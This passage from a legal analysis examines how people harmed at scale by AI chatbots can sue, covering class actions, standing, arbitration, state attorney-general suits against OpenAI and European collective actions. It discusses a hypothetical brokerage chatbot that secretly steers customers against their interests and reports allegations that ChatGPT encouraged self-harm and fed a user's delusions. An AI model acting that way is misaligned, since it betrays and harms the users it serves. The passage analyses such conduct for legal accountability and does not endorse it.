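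*Tyson* probably doesn't help a chatbot user, although she could rely on it if the chatbot's company had failed to keep records that the law required. The pork workers in *Tyson* all wore the gear, and they used an average only to show how long they took to put it on and take it off. In Self-Dealing Chatbot, a customer would have to use the average to show that she was harmed at all, and a 20% chance of harm would not prove that in her own suit. Proportionate damages would therefore need a statute.

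In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a drug company's case on whether a class may use evidence about a representative group to prove reliance, meaning that its members acted on a statement they heard, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Painters and Allied Trades District Council 82 Health Care Fund v. Takeda*. The question is important to chatbot users because the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues on film trivia are the kind of evidence they would want to use.

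### Class members who lost nothing

A statute could not remove every difficulty, because *TransUnion* requires every class member to have standing to recover damages in federal court. Four in five of the brokerage customers lost no money, and *TransUnion* did not decide whether a judge may certify a class that includes people like them.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to answer that question in *Laboratory Corp. of America Holdings v. Davis* (2025), a case about check-in kiosks at medical laboratories. Blind patients in California had sued Labcorp because they could not use the kiosks without help. State law provides at least $4,000 for each violation, and Labcorp faced damages of up to about $500 million a year. The company argued that the class included many blind patients who would have gone to the front desk anyway. On 5 June 2025, the Court dismissed the case in a one-sentence order without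 answering the question, probably because of a dispute about whether Labcorp had appealed the right order.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented alone. He would have held that common questions cannot predominate in a damages class that includes both injured and uninjured people. He also worried that inflated classes force companies to settle weak claims rather than risk ruin, and that companies pass the cost on to customers, workers and people with retirement savings. His rule would end a suit like Self-Dealing Chatbot. But it would also give a firm the most protection when the firm had made its injured customers hardest to distinguish from the others.

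The appeals courts remain divided over whether a class can include uninjured members. The Second and Eighth Circuits refuse to certify such a class, according to a summary of Labcorp's arguments in the National Law Review. Other circuits tolerate a very small number of uninjured members, and the Ninth Circuit has allowed more. A class that was 80% uninjured would fail under either of the two stricter approaches.

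Even the Ninth Circuit now demands more evidence of standing after a class is certified. Milliman, a company that sells medical histories to insurers, sent a report on James Healy that included another person's records. It attributed liver disease and diabetes to him, and a life insurer turned him down. His lawyers found 311,226 reports that included a record with a different social security number and at least one warning flag. The trial judge wanted some direct evidence that these reports were wrong, since a different number might be only a typing error. On appeal, Judge Sidney Thomas (2026) held in *Healy v. Milliman, Inc* that every member of a damages class needs evidence of standing before trial, but that circumstantial evidence can be enough. He sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether a jury could reasonably infer that the members had been injured.

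The ruling would help chatbot users whose logs contain a similar warning sign, such as a wrong date. It would do little for the brokerage customers. A mismatched number is a reason to think a particular report is wrong, but the 20% figure applies equally to every customer and suggests that each was probably not steered.

The brokerage customers might do better to define their injury as disloyalty, since all of them went to an adviser who owed them loyalty and got one that was biased against them. Courts have long let people sue disloyal trustees, sometimes without proof of a loss, so this injury resembles a traditional harm. The Supreme Court rejected a similar comparison in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), but the plaintiffs there were pensioners whose fixed monthly payments would have been the same however badly the fund's managers behaved. The brokerage customers bear their own gains and losses,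 which makes their argument stronger, though it is still untested.

Asking for a court order instead of damages avoids much of this. One named plaintiff with standing is enough, as Thomas noted in the Milliman case. If she could show that the chatbot was likely to steer her again, a judge could order the firm to fix the chatbot for everybody without identifying any past victims, though the firm would keep whatever money it had already made.

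The Supreme Court may soon get another chance to answer the *Labcorp* question, in a case with even smaller losses than the chatbot example. Kroger's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, concerns 10-cent bottle deposits that its Fred Meyer shops in Oregon charged on orange juice containers. The customers say state law did not allow deposits on those containers, and they want $200 in statutory damages for each one charged. Kroger says it had already refunded at least 1,275 deposits, or 11.6% of the total. Those figures imply about 11,000 deposits, worth $1,100 in total, and damages of up to $2.2 million. In May, the Ninth Circuit upheld certification of the class, including the customers who had received refunds.

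### Authors who each contributed almost nothing

In a probabilistic wrong, some people have good claims but nobody can tell who they are. Wilf-Townsend contrasts this with an aggregate wrong, in which no member has a good claim alone, even with perfect information, but the group seems to have one.

His example is the Minor Authors' Guild, an invented group of writers who have each published one unsuccessful book. A company unlawfully trains a language model on their books, and they sue for unjust enrichment, a claim to profits made at another's expense. The company shows that leaving out any single book would have made no difference to the model or its revenue. The writers show that without all their books, the model would not have been good enough to sell. If each writer's claim is considered separately, the company owes them nothing, even though it could not have made its profit without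 the group's books.

A court following the usual rules would probably reject the claim, because a class action normally combines claims that already exist. Wilf-Townsend thinks judges might extend unjust enrichment to cover the authors, since it is a flexible remedy, but other aggregate wrongs would need legislation.

Wrong answers from a chatbot could damage public knowledge in a similar way, since a hundred million of them might change what a country knows even though one makes no noticeable difference. But the case over biased advice ends with a sum of money that a court could divide among the class members. When the loss is societal in Smuha's sense, it is not clear what each member would be owed, or why people who never used the chatbot should be left out.

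### Laws written with class actions in mind

Wilf-Townsend suggests two ways for legislators to make it easier for people to bring AI cases together. One is to move liability upstream, from an AI system's effect on a person to the earlier decisions of the company that built it. In a copyright suit over what a model writes, a judge may have to compare each passage with each book and ask what the user typed. In a suit over training, the main question is whether a book was in the training data, which the court may be able to check against a list. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle one such upstream claim, a class action over pirated books it had downloaded.

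Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, took the same approach to discrimination, requiring developers to use reasonable care to prevent it. Only the state's attorney general could enforce that duty, so consumers could not bring class actions to enforce it. A law for brokerage chatbots could require firms to test for steering before release and let customers sue if they did not. Whether the firm had run the test would then be a question common to all the customers' claims.

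The other way is to require less proof of causation. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant had to record a video interview, which AI software then assessed. Baker said this amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not require. If he is right, every applicant who took the test can claim at least $500 without proving that CVS would otherwise have hired them. The judge found that Baker had standing because he had not received a notice the law entitled him to, but suggested that the missing notice might not be enough for applicants who never took the test.

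Laws of this kind can produce liability far greater than the harm. Illinois's law on biometric data once allowed damages for every scan of the same employee's finger, but in 2024 the legislature limited them to one award per person. Greenberg Traurig reports that the Seventh Circuit has since applied that limit to pending cases filed before the change. Damages proportionate to the loss would avoid this problem.

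### Arbitration clauses

A company can keep users out of court by including in its terms of service a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration and a waiver of class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such terms against a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a waiver against shopkeepers even though the expert study they needed would cost several hundred thousand dollars and the most any of them could win was $38,549.

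In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms sent most disputes with American users to individual arbitration and barred class actions, although new users had 30 days to opt out. Google's general terms and Anthropic's consumer terms instead sent disputes to courts in California. Companies can change their terms for future disputes, and a company that expected a class action over wrong answers would have good reason to do so.

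Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, which can be expensive for a company that has promised to pay the fees. This works less well for probabilistic wrongs, because each arbitrator would see one customer with a one in five chance of having been steered. Winning a few cases also may not help other customers. In *O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare*, two arbitrators found a nursing agency's arbitration agreements invalid and two upheld them. A judge relied on the two rulings against the agreements to release 255 other employees from them, but the Ninth Circuit reversed her order in 2026 because each employee had agreed to arbitrate individually.

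### Frank v. Gaos and money for charities

When a class action succeeds but each member's share is tiny, courts have sometimes approved cy pres awards, which instead pay the money to a charity or university whose work is supposed to benefit the class.

In the best-known example, Google users sued the company for passing their search terms to the websites they clicked on. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million, of which more than $2 million was for the lawyers and about $5.3 million was to go to six organisations that worked on internet privacy. The class had about 129 million members, so dividing the $5.3 million equally would have given each of them about four cents. The members received no money, and Google could continue the practice as long as it explained it more clearly on its website.

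Ted Frank, a lawyer who campaigns against settlements of this kind, belonged to the class and objected. He argued that people should not have to give up their claims in exchange for a gift to someone else, and noted that some recipients already had ties to Google or the class's lawyers. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether such settlements are allowed. But in *Frank v. Gaos* (2019) it sent the case back because no court had properly considered whether any named plaintiff had standing after *Spokeo*. Only Justice Clarence Thomas would have decided the main question, and he would have rejected the settlement because it gave the class no relief.

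Frank's objection is strong if class actions are meant to compensate people, but if they are meant to deter companies, who gets the money matters less, as long as the company pays enough. A charity that tested chatbots and published the results might help misinformed users more than giving them four cents each. But the company and the class's lawyers negotiate who receives the money, and neither has much reason to choose the charity that would cause the company the most trouble.

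The Google case also suggests that small payments are sometimes more practical than they look. The company later agreed to a new $23 million settlement that paid people who filed a claim an estimated $7 to $8 each. The payments could be that large because very few eligible users were expected to apply, so most of the class still got nothing.

### The chatbot's users as a class

Combining the claims of the 100 million users in the chatbot example would remove the obstacle of cost. Even a $10 million case would cost only ten cents per user, compared with an average loss of 50 cents. The company could pay subscribers by crediting their accounts, which would be cheaper than sending cheques and better for subscribers than a donation to charity.

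Proportionate damages would partly solve the problem of proving who lost money. How well they would compensate people depends on how far the company's records could narrow the class. In the earlier version of the example, 40 million users received a careless false answer, 10 million acted on one, and five million lost $10 each. Before lawyers' fees, the $50 million could be shared in these ways.

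| Who shares the money | Number of people | Payment to each | Part of a $10 loss repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 million | $0.50 | 5% |
| Users who received a false answer | 40 million | $1.25 | 12.5% |
| Users who acted on one | 10 million | $5 | 50% |
| Users who lost money | 5 million | $10 | 100% |

The company's logs could rarely be used to narrow the class to fewer than the 40 million. The company would pay the same total in every case, so a legislature that cared mainly about deterrence could accept the class in the first or second row. A federal court probably could not, because most people in those classes would lack standing. Even among the 10 million who acted on a false answer, each person's chance of having lost money is one half, just short of more likely than not.

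Combining users' claims in a class action would not give them an injury or a legal right that they lacked individually. The brokerage customers have an advantage because their firm had a duty to put their interests first. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such duty, even if many people ask the chatbot about late fees.

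## State attorneys general and state courts: the suits against OpenAI

A state attorney general can sue over widespread deception without forming a class, and a company's arbitration agreement with its users does not bind the state. Between June and October 2026, at least ten attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. They accuse the company of hurting particular people, many of them teenagers, and of misleading everyone else about how safe and reliable the chatbot is.

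### Florida's complaint

Florida sued first. On 1 June its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. Florida's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which forbids deceptive, unfair and unconscionable business practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is asking for an order against the practices, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and money to repair the nuisance. It is also asking for damages, which the Florida Attorney General's Office says it is seeking "on behalf of the people of Florida".

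Much of the complaint is about identifiable victims. They include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan it, and the people shot at Florida State University in 2025 by a student who had asked ChatGPT how his gun worked. Another is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery.

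The harms closest to the chatbot example take up 17 of the 141 paragraphs of factual allegations. Six of those 17 are about unreliability. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as a help with farming, health care and research without disclosing in the advertisements that it can be wrong. As evidence, Florida cites lawyers who filed invented cases, bad tax advice, and the European Broadcasting Union's finding that 45% of AI news answers had a significant issue. Florida treats that figure as an error rate, but it counts every kind of significant issue and covers three assistants besides ChatGPT. OpenAI can also point to its general warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

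The other 11 paragraphs allege that ChatGPT weakens its users' ability to think. Florida relies heavily on an MIT Media Lab experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity and had trouble remembering their essays. The experiment had 54 participants, so it is weak support for a claim about millions of Floridians. Still, it is striking that a state has asked a court to treat lost critical thinking as a harm to consumers.

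Florida based one claim on breaches of a federal children's privacy law, though it stated that it was suing only under Florida law. By July the case was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon, and the state was asking for its return to state court (Breckenridge 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The case returned to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

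### Eight more states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona's are Republicans and that 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in the month (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

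Arkansas is suing under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law protecting children's and teenagers' data online. It alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe despite knowing that it had encouraged self-harm, fed delusions and given bad medical advice. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that the state wants $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, and refunds for users. Arkansas also asks the court to suspend tests of the company's most capable models until independent monitors have verified its safeguards. Such an order would be unusual in a consumer protection case and hard to connect to what OpenAI told customers.

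Nebraska is suing under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. Its attorney general, Mike Hilgers, also cited research on harm to critical thinking, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), but the public announcement, like Florida's, discusses children first.

OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would work with states on industry-wide policies. Its legal arguments are clearer in private suits over the Florida State shooting, where it has argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the Florida courts agreed, the state's product liability claims would fail.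 The state's deception claims would not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, because they concern what OpenAI said in selling it.

All these cases are at an early stage, and how much the states must prove about actual victims depends on the claim.

| Florida's claim | What the state has to show | Whose harm matters |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to her detriment | Nobody in particular, if the state wants only penalties or an order |
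| Unfair practice | In its injury-based form, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Consumers as a group |
| Negligence, product liability | A careless act or a defect that caused harm | Injured people |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false statement that people relied on and lost by | People who believed it |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right common to the public | The community |

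### Why the state does not need an injured consumer

In Justice Kavanaugh's *TransUnion* example, a woman who gets home safely despite a reckless driver on the road cannot collect damages. A police officer can still fine the driver, because the state is enforcing its own law, and a breach of that law injures the state as lawmaker. Deceptive-practices statutes work the same way. Florida has to show that OpenAI's advertising was likely to mislead a reasonable person. Unless it seeks to recover consumers' losses, it does not need evidence that someone read a particular advertisement, believed it and lost money.

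This removes two of the chatbot user's obstacles, since the state needs neither a personal injury nor a claim worth more than the cost of bringing it. But it raises the problem of how to count violations. Suppose five million of the users in the chatbot example live in one state and together lose $2.5 million a year, and the company ran 20 misleading advertisements there. If each advertisement counts as a violation, the maximum penalty at $10,000 each is $200,000, or 8% of the annual loss. If each user counts as a violation, the maximum is $50 billion. Judges choose a figure below the maximum, but the range is so wide that nobody can predict how strongly the law will deter violations.

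A deception claim also covers only a mismatch between what a company says about its product and what it sells. If the chatbot's maker advertised it as "often wrong about deadlines", there would be no deception, even though the chatbot would still give wrong deadlines.

Unfairness may be more useful because it concerns the practice itself. The FTC, whose governing statute was the model for many state laws, explained in a 1980 policy statement that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people. A federal appeals court applied that idea in *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), holding that a pest control company had caused substantial injury by raising annual fees it had promised to keep fixed. The increases affected about 207,000 customers and brought in more than $7 million over four years, which is about $34 per customer, or less than $9 a year.

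On that reasoning, the $50 million in the chatbot example is a substantial injury. The company would argue that users could have avoided it by checking, but people who have to check every answer gain little by asking. It would also argue that the chatbot's benefits far outweigh $50 million, which is probably true, but the better comparison is between the harm from the errors and the cost of preventing them. If $20 million of extra testing would have prevented them all, the company's decision to skip that testing gave users no benefit worth $50 million. Of existing American law, this probably fits the chatbot example best. The state could prove its claim with a study of the whole population of users, though it would still need a reliable estimate of the $50 million.

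### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can use the same concepts nationally, but its powers are limited. Private people cannot sue under the FTC Act. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the agency's main power to seek court orders does not allow it to win refunds for consumers. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Subpoenas are demands for information and do not in themselves accuse either company of wrongdoing.

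The FTC's priorities also change with its leadership. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews not based on anyone's experience. The company accepted an order to stop offering the service. In December 2025, under a new administration, the FTC cancelled the order, partly because the original complaint had relied on what users might do with the tool. Fake reviews are an example of AI text that makes public information worse, but no private plaintiff could take over the federal case after the FTC changed its policy.

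### Parens patriae and "special solicitude"

The doctrine of parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country", lets a state sue to protect the well-being of its residents as a whole, even when no deceptive-practices law covers the harm. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico alleged that apple growers in Virginia had discriminated against its workers. Only 787 temporary jobs were at stake, and Puerto Rico had about three million people. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because discrimination also affected Puerto Ricans who had no interest in those jobs.

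*Snapp* requires that the state have an interest of its own, apart from those of particular residents, and that the harm affect a substantial part of its population. The Court suggested asking whether a state would be likely to address the harm by passing laws. A decline in public knowledge might qualify, since states run schools and legislate against fraud. This route to standing comes closer than any other in American law to recognising societal harm in Smuha's sense. But it only settles who may sue, and the state would still have to identify a law that the AI company had broken.

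In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court went further. Massachusetts and other plaintiffs challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Climate change affects everyone, and American transport produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, held that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were submerging land it owned. He said the state deserved "special solicitude" because it was protecting its own territory and Congress had given it a right to challenge the agency's decision. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, saw no basis for treating states differently from other plaintiffs.

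The Court has rarely relied on special solicitude since. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana objected that federal officials were arresting too few immigrants, which they said raised state spending on prisons and social services. Eight justices agreed that the states could not sue. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, noted that the majority had not relied on special solicitude and advised lower courts to "leave that idea on the shelf". In *Murthy*, the Court also refused to let states sue the federal government on behalf of citizens whose posts had disappeared.

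The retreat matters most to a state that wants to force a federal agency to regulate AI. It barely affects the suits against OpenAI, because in those the states are enforcing their own laws in their own courts.

### Public nuisance

Florida's tenth claim, public nuisance, is the one most obviously about the community. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public holds in common, such as the right to use a road or a river. Unusually, the fact that everybody shares the harm is part of the claim. A private person can usually sue only if the nuisance has hurt her in a different way from everyone else, so these suits are mostly left to officials.

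States and cities used this theory against opioid companies, with more success in settlements than on appeal. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards one year of treatment and prevention programmes. The state's supreme court reversed the judgment in 2021 by five votes to one. It held that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product, and that a public right is more than many private rights added together. It also noted that the company had sold only about 3% of the prescription opioids in the state. But opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements nationwide, many of them to end nuisance claims.

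School districts and some states, including New Mexico, have since brought nuisance claims against social media companies. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the new suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. States had also used consumer protection laws against Meta, so the settlement is weak evidence of how strong the nuisance claims were.

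The Oklahoma court's distinction is close to Smuha's line between collective and societal harm, and it would be a problem for a suit over wrong answers. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, contrasts public rights with each person's right not to be defrauded. One hundred million people with wrong refund deadlines look like 100 million private wrongs. A state would do better to argue that AI text had damaged something people share, such as the reliability of the court records that Florida's judges worry about. Florida itself makes a more cautious argument, which lists public health, safety and peace as the rights at stake and includes "cognitive decline" among the threats to them.

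### Private plaintiffs in state courts

Article III does not bind state courts, so each state decides who may sue in its courts, and a plaintiff who lacks federal standing under *TransUnion* may still be able to sue in state court. Justice Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company might therefore gain little from its victory, since consumers could bring some of the same claims in state court.

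*Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) shows that a state can let people sue over a violation of a statute without showing any further harm. Six Flags scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumb for a season pass, and his mother sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to explain why it is collecting such data and to get written consent. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the scan. The Act lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. The Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that a person is aggrieved when a company violates their rights under the Act.

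*Fausett v. Walgreen* (2025) shows why the word "aggrieved" mattered. A shopper sued because a receipt showed too many digits of her payment card, which breached the same federal credit reporting law as in *TransUnion*. The Illinois court found that this law had no similar language letting her sue without harm, so she had to show a concrete injury, which she could not do. If an Illinois law let any user "aggrieved" by a careless false answer claim a fixed sum, it could therefore help the 30 million users in the chatbot example who received such an answer but did not act on it. They would have to live in Illinois and be able to find the answer.

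California has moved the other way. Its Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used it to demand money from large numbers of small businesses over minor violations, and in 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs, but not prosecutors, to have lost money or property. The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's supreme court let shoppers sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." that they would not otherwise have bought. Someone who paid for a chatbot subscription because of a false claim about its accuracy could make the same argument, but not someone who used the free version and cannot trace a loss such as a late fee to it.

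### Who should enforce state AI laws

Colorado left enforcement of its 2024 AI law to the attorney general alone, and the legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, generally favour leaving enforcement to officials. They argue that private suits over technical violations enrich lawyers, do little for consumers and force companies to settle weak claims. They can point to Illinois, where the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning the fingers of about 9,500 employees, before the legislature limited such awards.

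Supporters of private suits reply that officials have too few staff, or too little interest, to enforce the law alone. Some officials agree. In 2018 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged legislators to let consumers sue under the state's new privacy law because his office lacked the resources to enforce it alone.

Texas and Illinois offer a rough comparison of public and private enforcement. Texas passed its own biometric privacy law in 2009 and let only the attorney general enforce it. He first sued under it in February 2022, against Meta, a year after a court approved a $650 million settlement of private claims in Illinois. Texas then won $1.4 billion, more than twice as much. In the Illinois case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15%, and users who filed claims got several hundred dollars each, while the Texas money went to the state. The attorney general was very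 effective once he sued, but he did so only after 13 years and a successful private lawsuit in another state.

Public and private enforcement are also harder to separate than the debate suggests. Florida's outside counsel in its suit against OpenAI is Keller Postman, a law firm known for bringing mass claims against companies (Keller Postman, 2026). States often pay such firms a share of the money recovered. An attorney general can still overrule outside lawyers, and answers to voters for the result.

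Most attorneys general are elected, so voters influence which cases they bring, and a child's death is a far more compelling reason to sue than a loss of 50 cents. The suits against OpenAI suggest that officials will include damage to knowledge in a case they have other reasons to bring. The suits are weaker evidence that anyone would sue over that damage alone. A law could let private people sue when officials do not, but only for a court order and lawyers' fees. This would work much like an environmental citizen suit and leave little for a profit-seeking lawyer to exploit.

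### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, so the task force must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law.

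In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome, while leaving states free to apply general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety to AI companies. Preemption on those terms would leave most of the claims against OpenAI intact, because deceptive-practices laws apply to every business. It would threaten a state law written for chatbots much more, such as one that limits wrong answers or requires companies to publish error rates.

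## Collective actions in Europe: Lloyd v. Google and Bits of Freedom v. Meta

European courts are not bound by Article III, and some let an organisation sue on the public's behalf without naming an injured person. Compensation is harder to get because claimants must usually show that they personally suffered damage. In Britain, this requirement stopped a mass claim almost as effectively as the American standing test would have.

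### Lloyd v. Google

Between August 2011 and February 2012, Google allegedly tracked the browsing of more than four million iPhone users in England and Wales without their consent. Apple's Safari browser was supposed to block third-party cookies, small files that advertisers use to follow people from one website to another. Google allegedly found a way around the block and let advertisers target groups such as "football lovers". In 2012 it agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges over the same conduct. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner funded by a commercial litigation funder, then sued Google in London on behalf of all the users. His side suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

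England has no general equivalent of the American class action. People can bring claims as a group, but each person has to sign up, and few do so for small sums. Price-fixing of replica football shirts affected at least 1.2 million people, but 130 joined the lawsuit. Lloyd instead used an old procedure that lets one person represent everybody with "the same interest" in a claim, without asking them. The procedure works for damages only if a judge can calculate everyone's entitlement in the same way, as when a company charges all its customers the same unlawful fee. Lloyd therefore argued that every user had suffered the same minimum harm, losing control of their data.

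The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in November 2021. One of the two reasons Lord Leggatt (2021) gave in *Lloyd v Google LLC* concerned the Data Protection Act 1998, which let a person claim compensation if she suffered damage "by reason of" a breach. He read this to mean that the damage had to be a consequence of the breach, such as lost money or distress, and not the breach itself.

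His other reason would have defeated the claim even if loss of control had counted as damage. Google might have tracked a heavy internet user for months, but Lloyd could rely only on facts that were true of everyone he represented. The least affected person had visited one website and received one cookie. Leggatt asked what that person could have charged Google for permission to place a cookie without using it to collect anything, and concluded that the permission was worth nothing.

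The US Supreme Court had decided the similar case of *TransUnion* less than five months earlier. In both cases, a company had allegedly mishandled data about a large group, and the court refused to award money to people who could show no more than that. But Leggatt thought a court could hear a claim from Lloyd. He saw no legitimate objection to one seeking a declaration that Google had broken the law and that any user who had suffered damage was entitled to compensation. The users could then have sued for their own losses. Lloyd had not asked for this, presumably because a declaration would have earned his funder nothing and the later claims would have cost more than they were worth. Part of the obstacle was therefore the familiar problem of negative-value claims.

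The two-stage approach is possible if someone will fund it. Data Privacy Stichting, a Dutch foundation, won a declaration against Meta in 2023 and began a second collective action in 2024 that builds on that ruling.

*Lloyd* would be a serious problem for the users in the chatbot example, because the least affected of the 100 million received only correct answers. Limiting the claim to the 40 million who received a careless false answer would not help much, because the least affected of those ignored it. Changing the legal basis may not help either. Brick Court Chambers' *Scope for representative proceedings for misuse of private information* (2023) describes a suit over patient records that a London hospital trust had given to Google's DeepMind. The claimant relied on the tort of misuse of private information, which can support damages for loss of control alone. He lost in the High Court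 in 2023 and on appeal the next year, because the judges again assessed the claim by the least affected patient.

Competition law is the exception because Parliament has allowed a specialist tribunal to award damages to a whole class without working out what each member lost. A tribunal with the same power in cases about careless chatbot answers could award the $50 million, but no such law exists.

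### Österreichische Post and the proof of damage

The Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU Court) faced a similar question under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. One man, upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, claimed €1,000, although the company had not shared the guess with anyone.

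In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must also show damage and a causal link between the two. But the damage can be non-material, such as distress, and there is no minimum level of seriousness. This is close to the American rule that an injury can be an "identifiable trifle". The court has since accepted that even a brief loss of control over personal data can count, provided the person shows that she suffered damage from it.

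National courts still have to decide whether millions of people can show this together. In October 2025 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a more generous view than Leggatt in a case against TikTok. The lower court had thought each user would have to prove non-material harm individually. According to the legal services company Epiq, the appeal court held that differences between users do not stop a judge from assessing this harm collectively. The ruling concerned which claims could go forward, so nobody has won any money from it yet. Tar (2025), in *TikTok ruling expands path for privacy collective claims in the Netherlands*, noted that a related case against Amazon was then pending at the EU Court.

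Even the generous view may not help the chatbot user, because these cases concern what companies did with personal data, and an outdated refund deadline is not data about her.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, avoided the question of damage by not seeking compensation. It sued Meta in September 2025, seven weeks before a national election, over how Facebook and Instagram choose what people see. By default, both apps select posts by profiling, which means using data about a user's behaviour to predict what will hold her attention. Users could switch to a chronological feed, but the option was hard to find. On Instagram's Android app, for example, it was behind the company's logo. The apps also switched back to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them.

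Bits of Freedom relied on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. Article 27(3) requires them to make the choice between versions "directly and easily accessible". On 2 October 2025, a judge at the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken both rules. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes his reasoning that making users choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. He also found that this violated the Act's ban on manipulative design. He treated control over the feed as part of people's freedom to gather information, which he considered essential to elections.

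The court gave Meta two weeks to make the apps remember each user's choice and to make the option easier to find. For each day of delay, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to €5 million. The order covers only users in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Jahangir (2025, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*) describes the ruling as one of the first in Europe to apply key parts of the Digital Services Act in a civil case.

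Bits of Freedom could sue because the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation or association sue to protect the similar interests of other people, if its charter covers those interests and it represents them adequately. In its summary of the writ, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), the group said it was suing for all Dutch users of the two apps and, in effect, for every resident of the country. It alleged that Meta's conduct distorted public debate, reduced the variety of information people received and endangered democratic processes. A US federal judge would probably call most of that a generalized grievance, and the readers in *Murthy* lost with a narrower theory.

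Bits of Freedom's right to sue was barely in dispute. On appeal, Meta argued only that the group had not properly consulted it before suing, which Dutch law requires. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) because the two sides had discussed the issues, and it noted Meta's acceptance that the group met the other conditions. The case is therefore good evidence that a Dutch group can sue over an informational harm to everybody, but the court did not have to decide how far that right extends.

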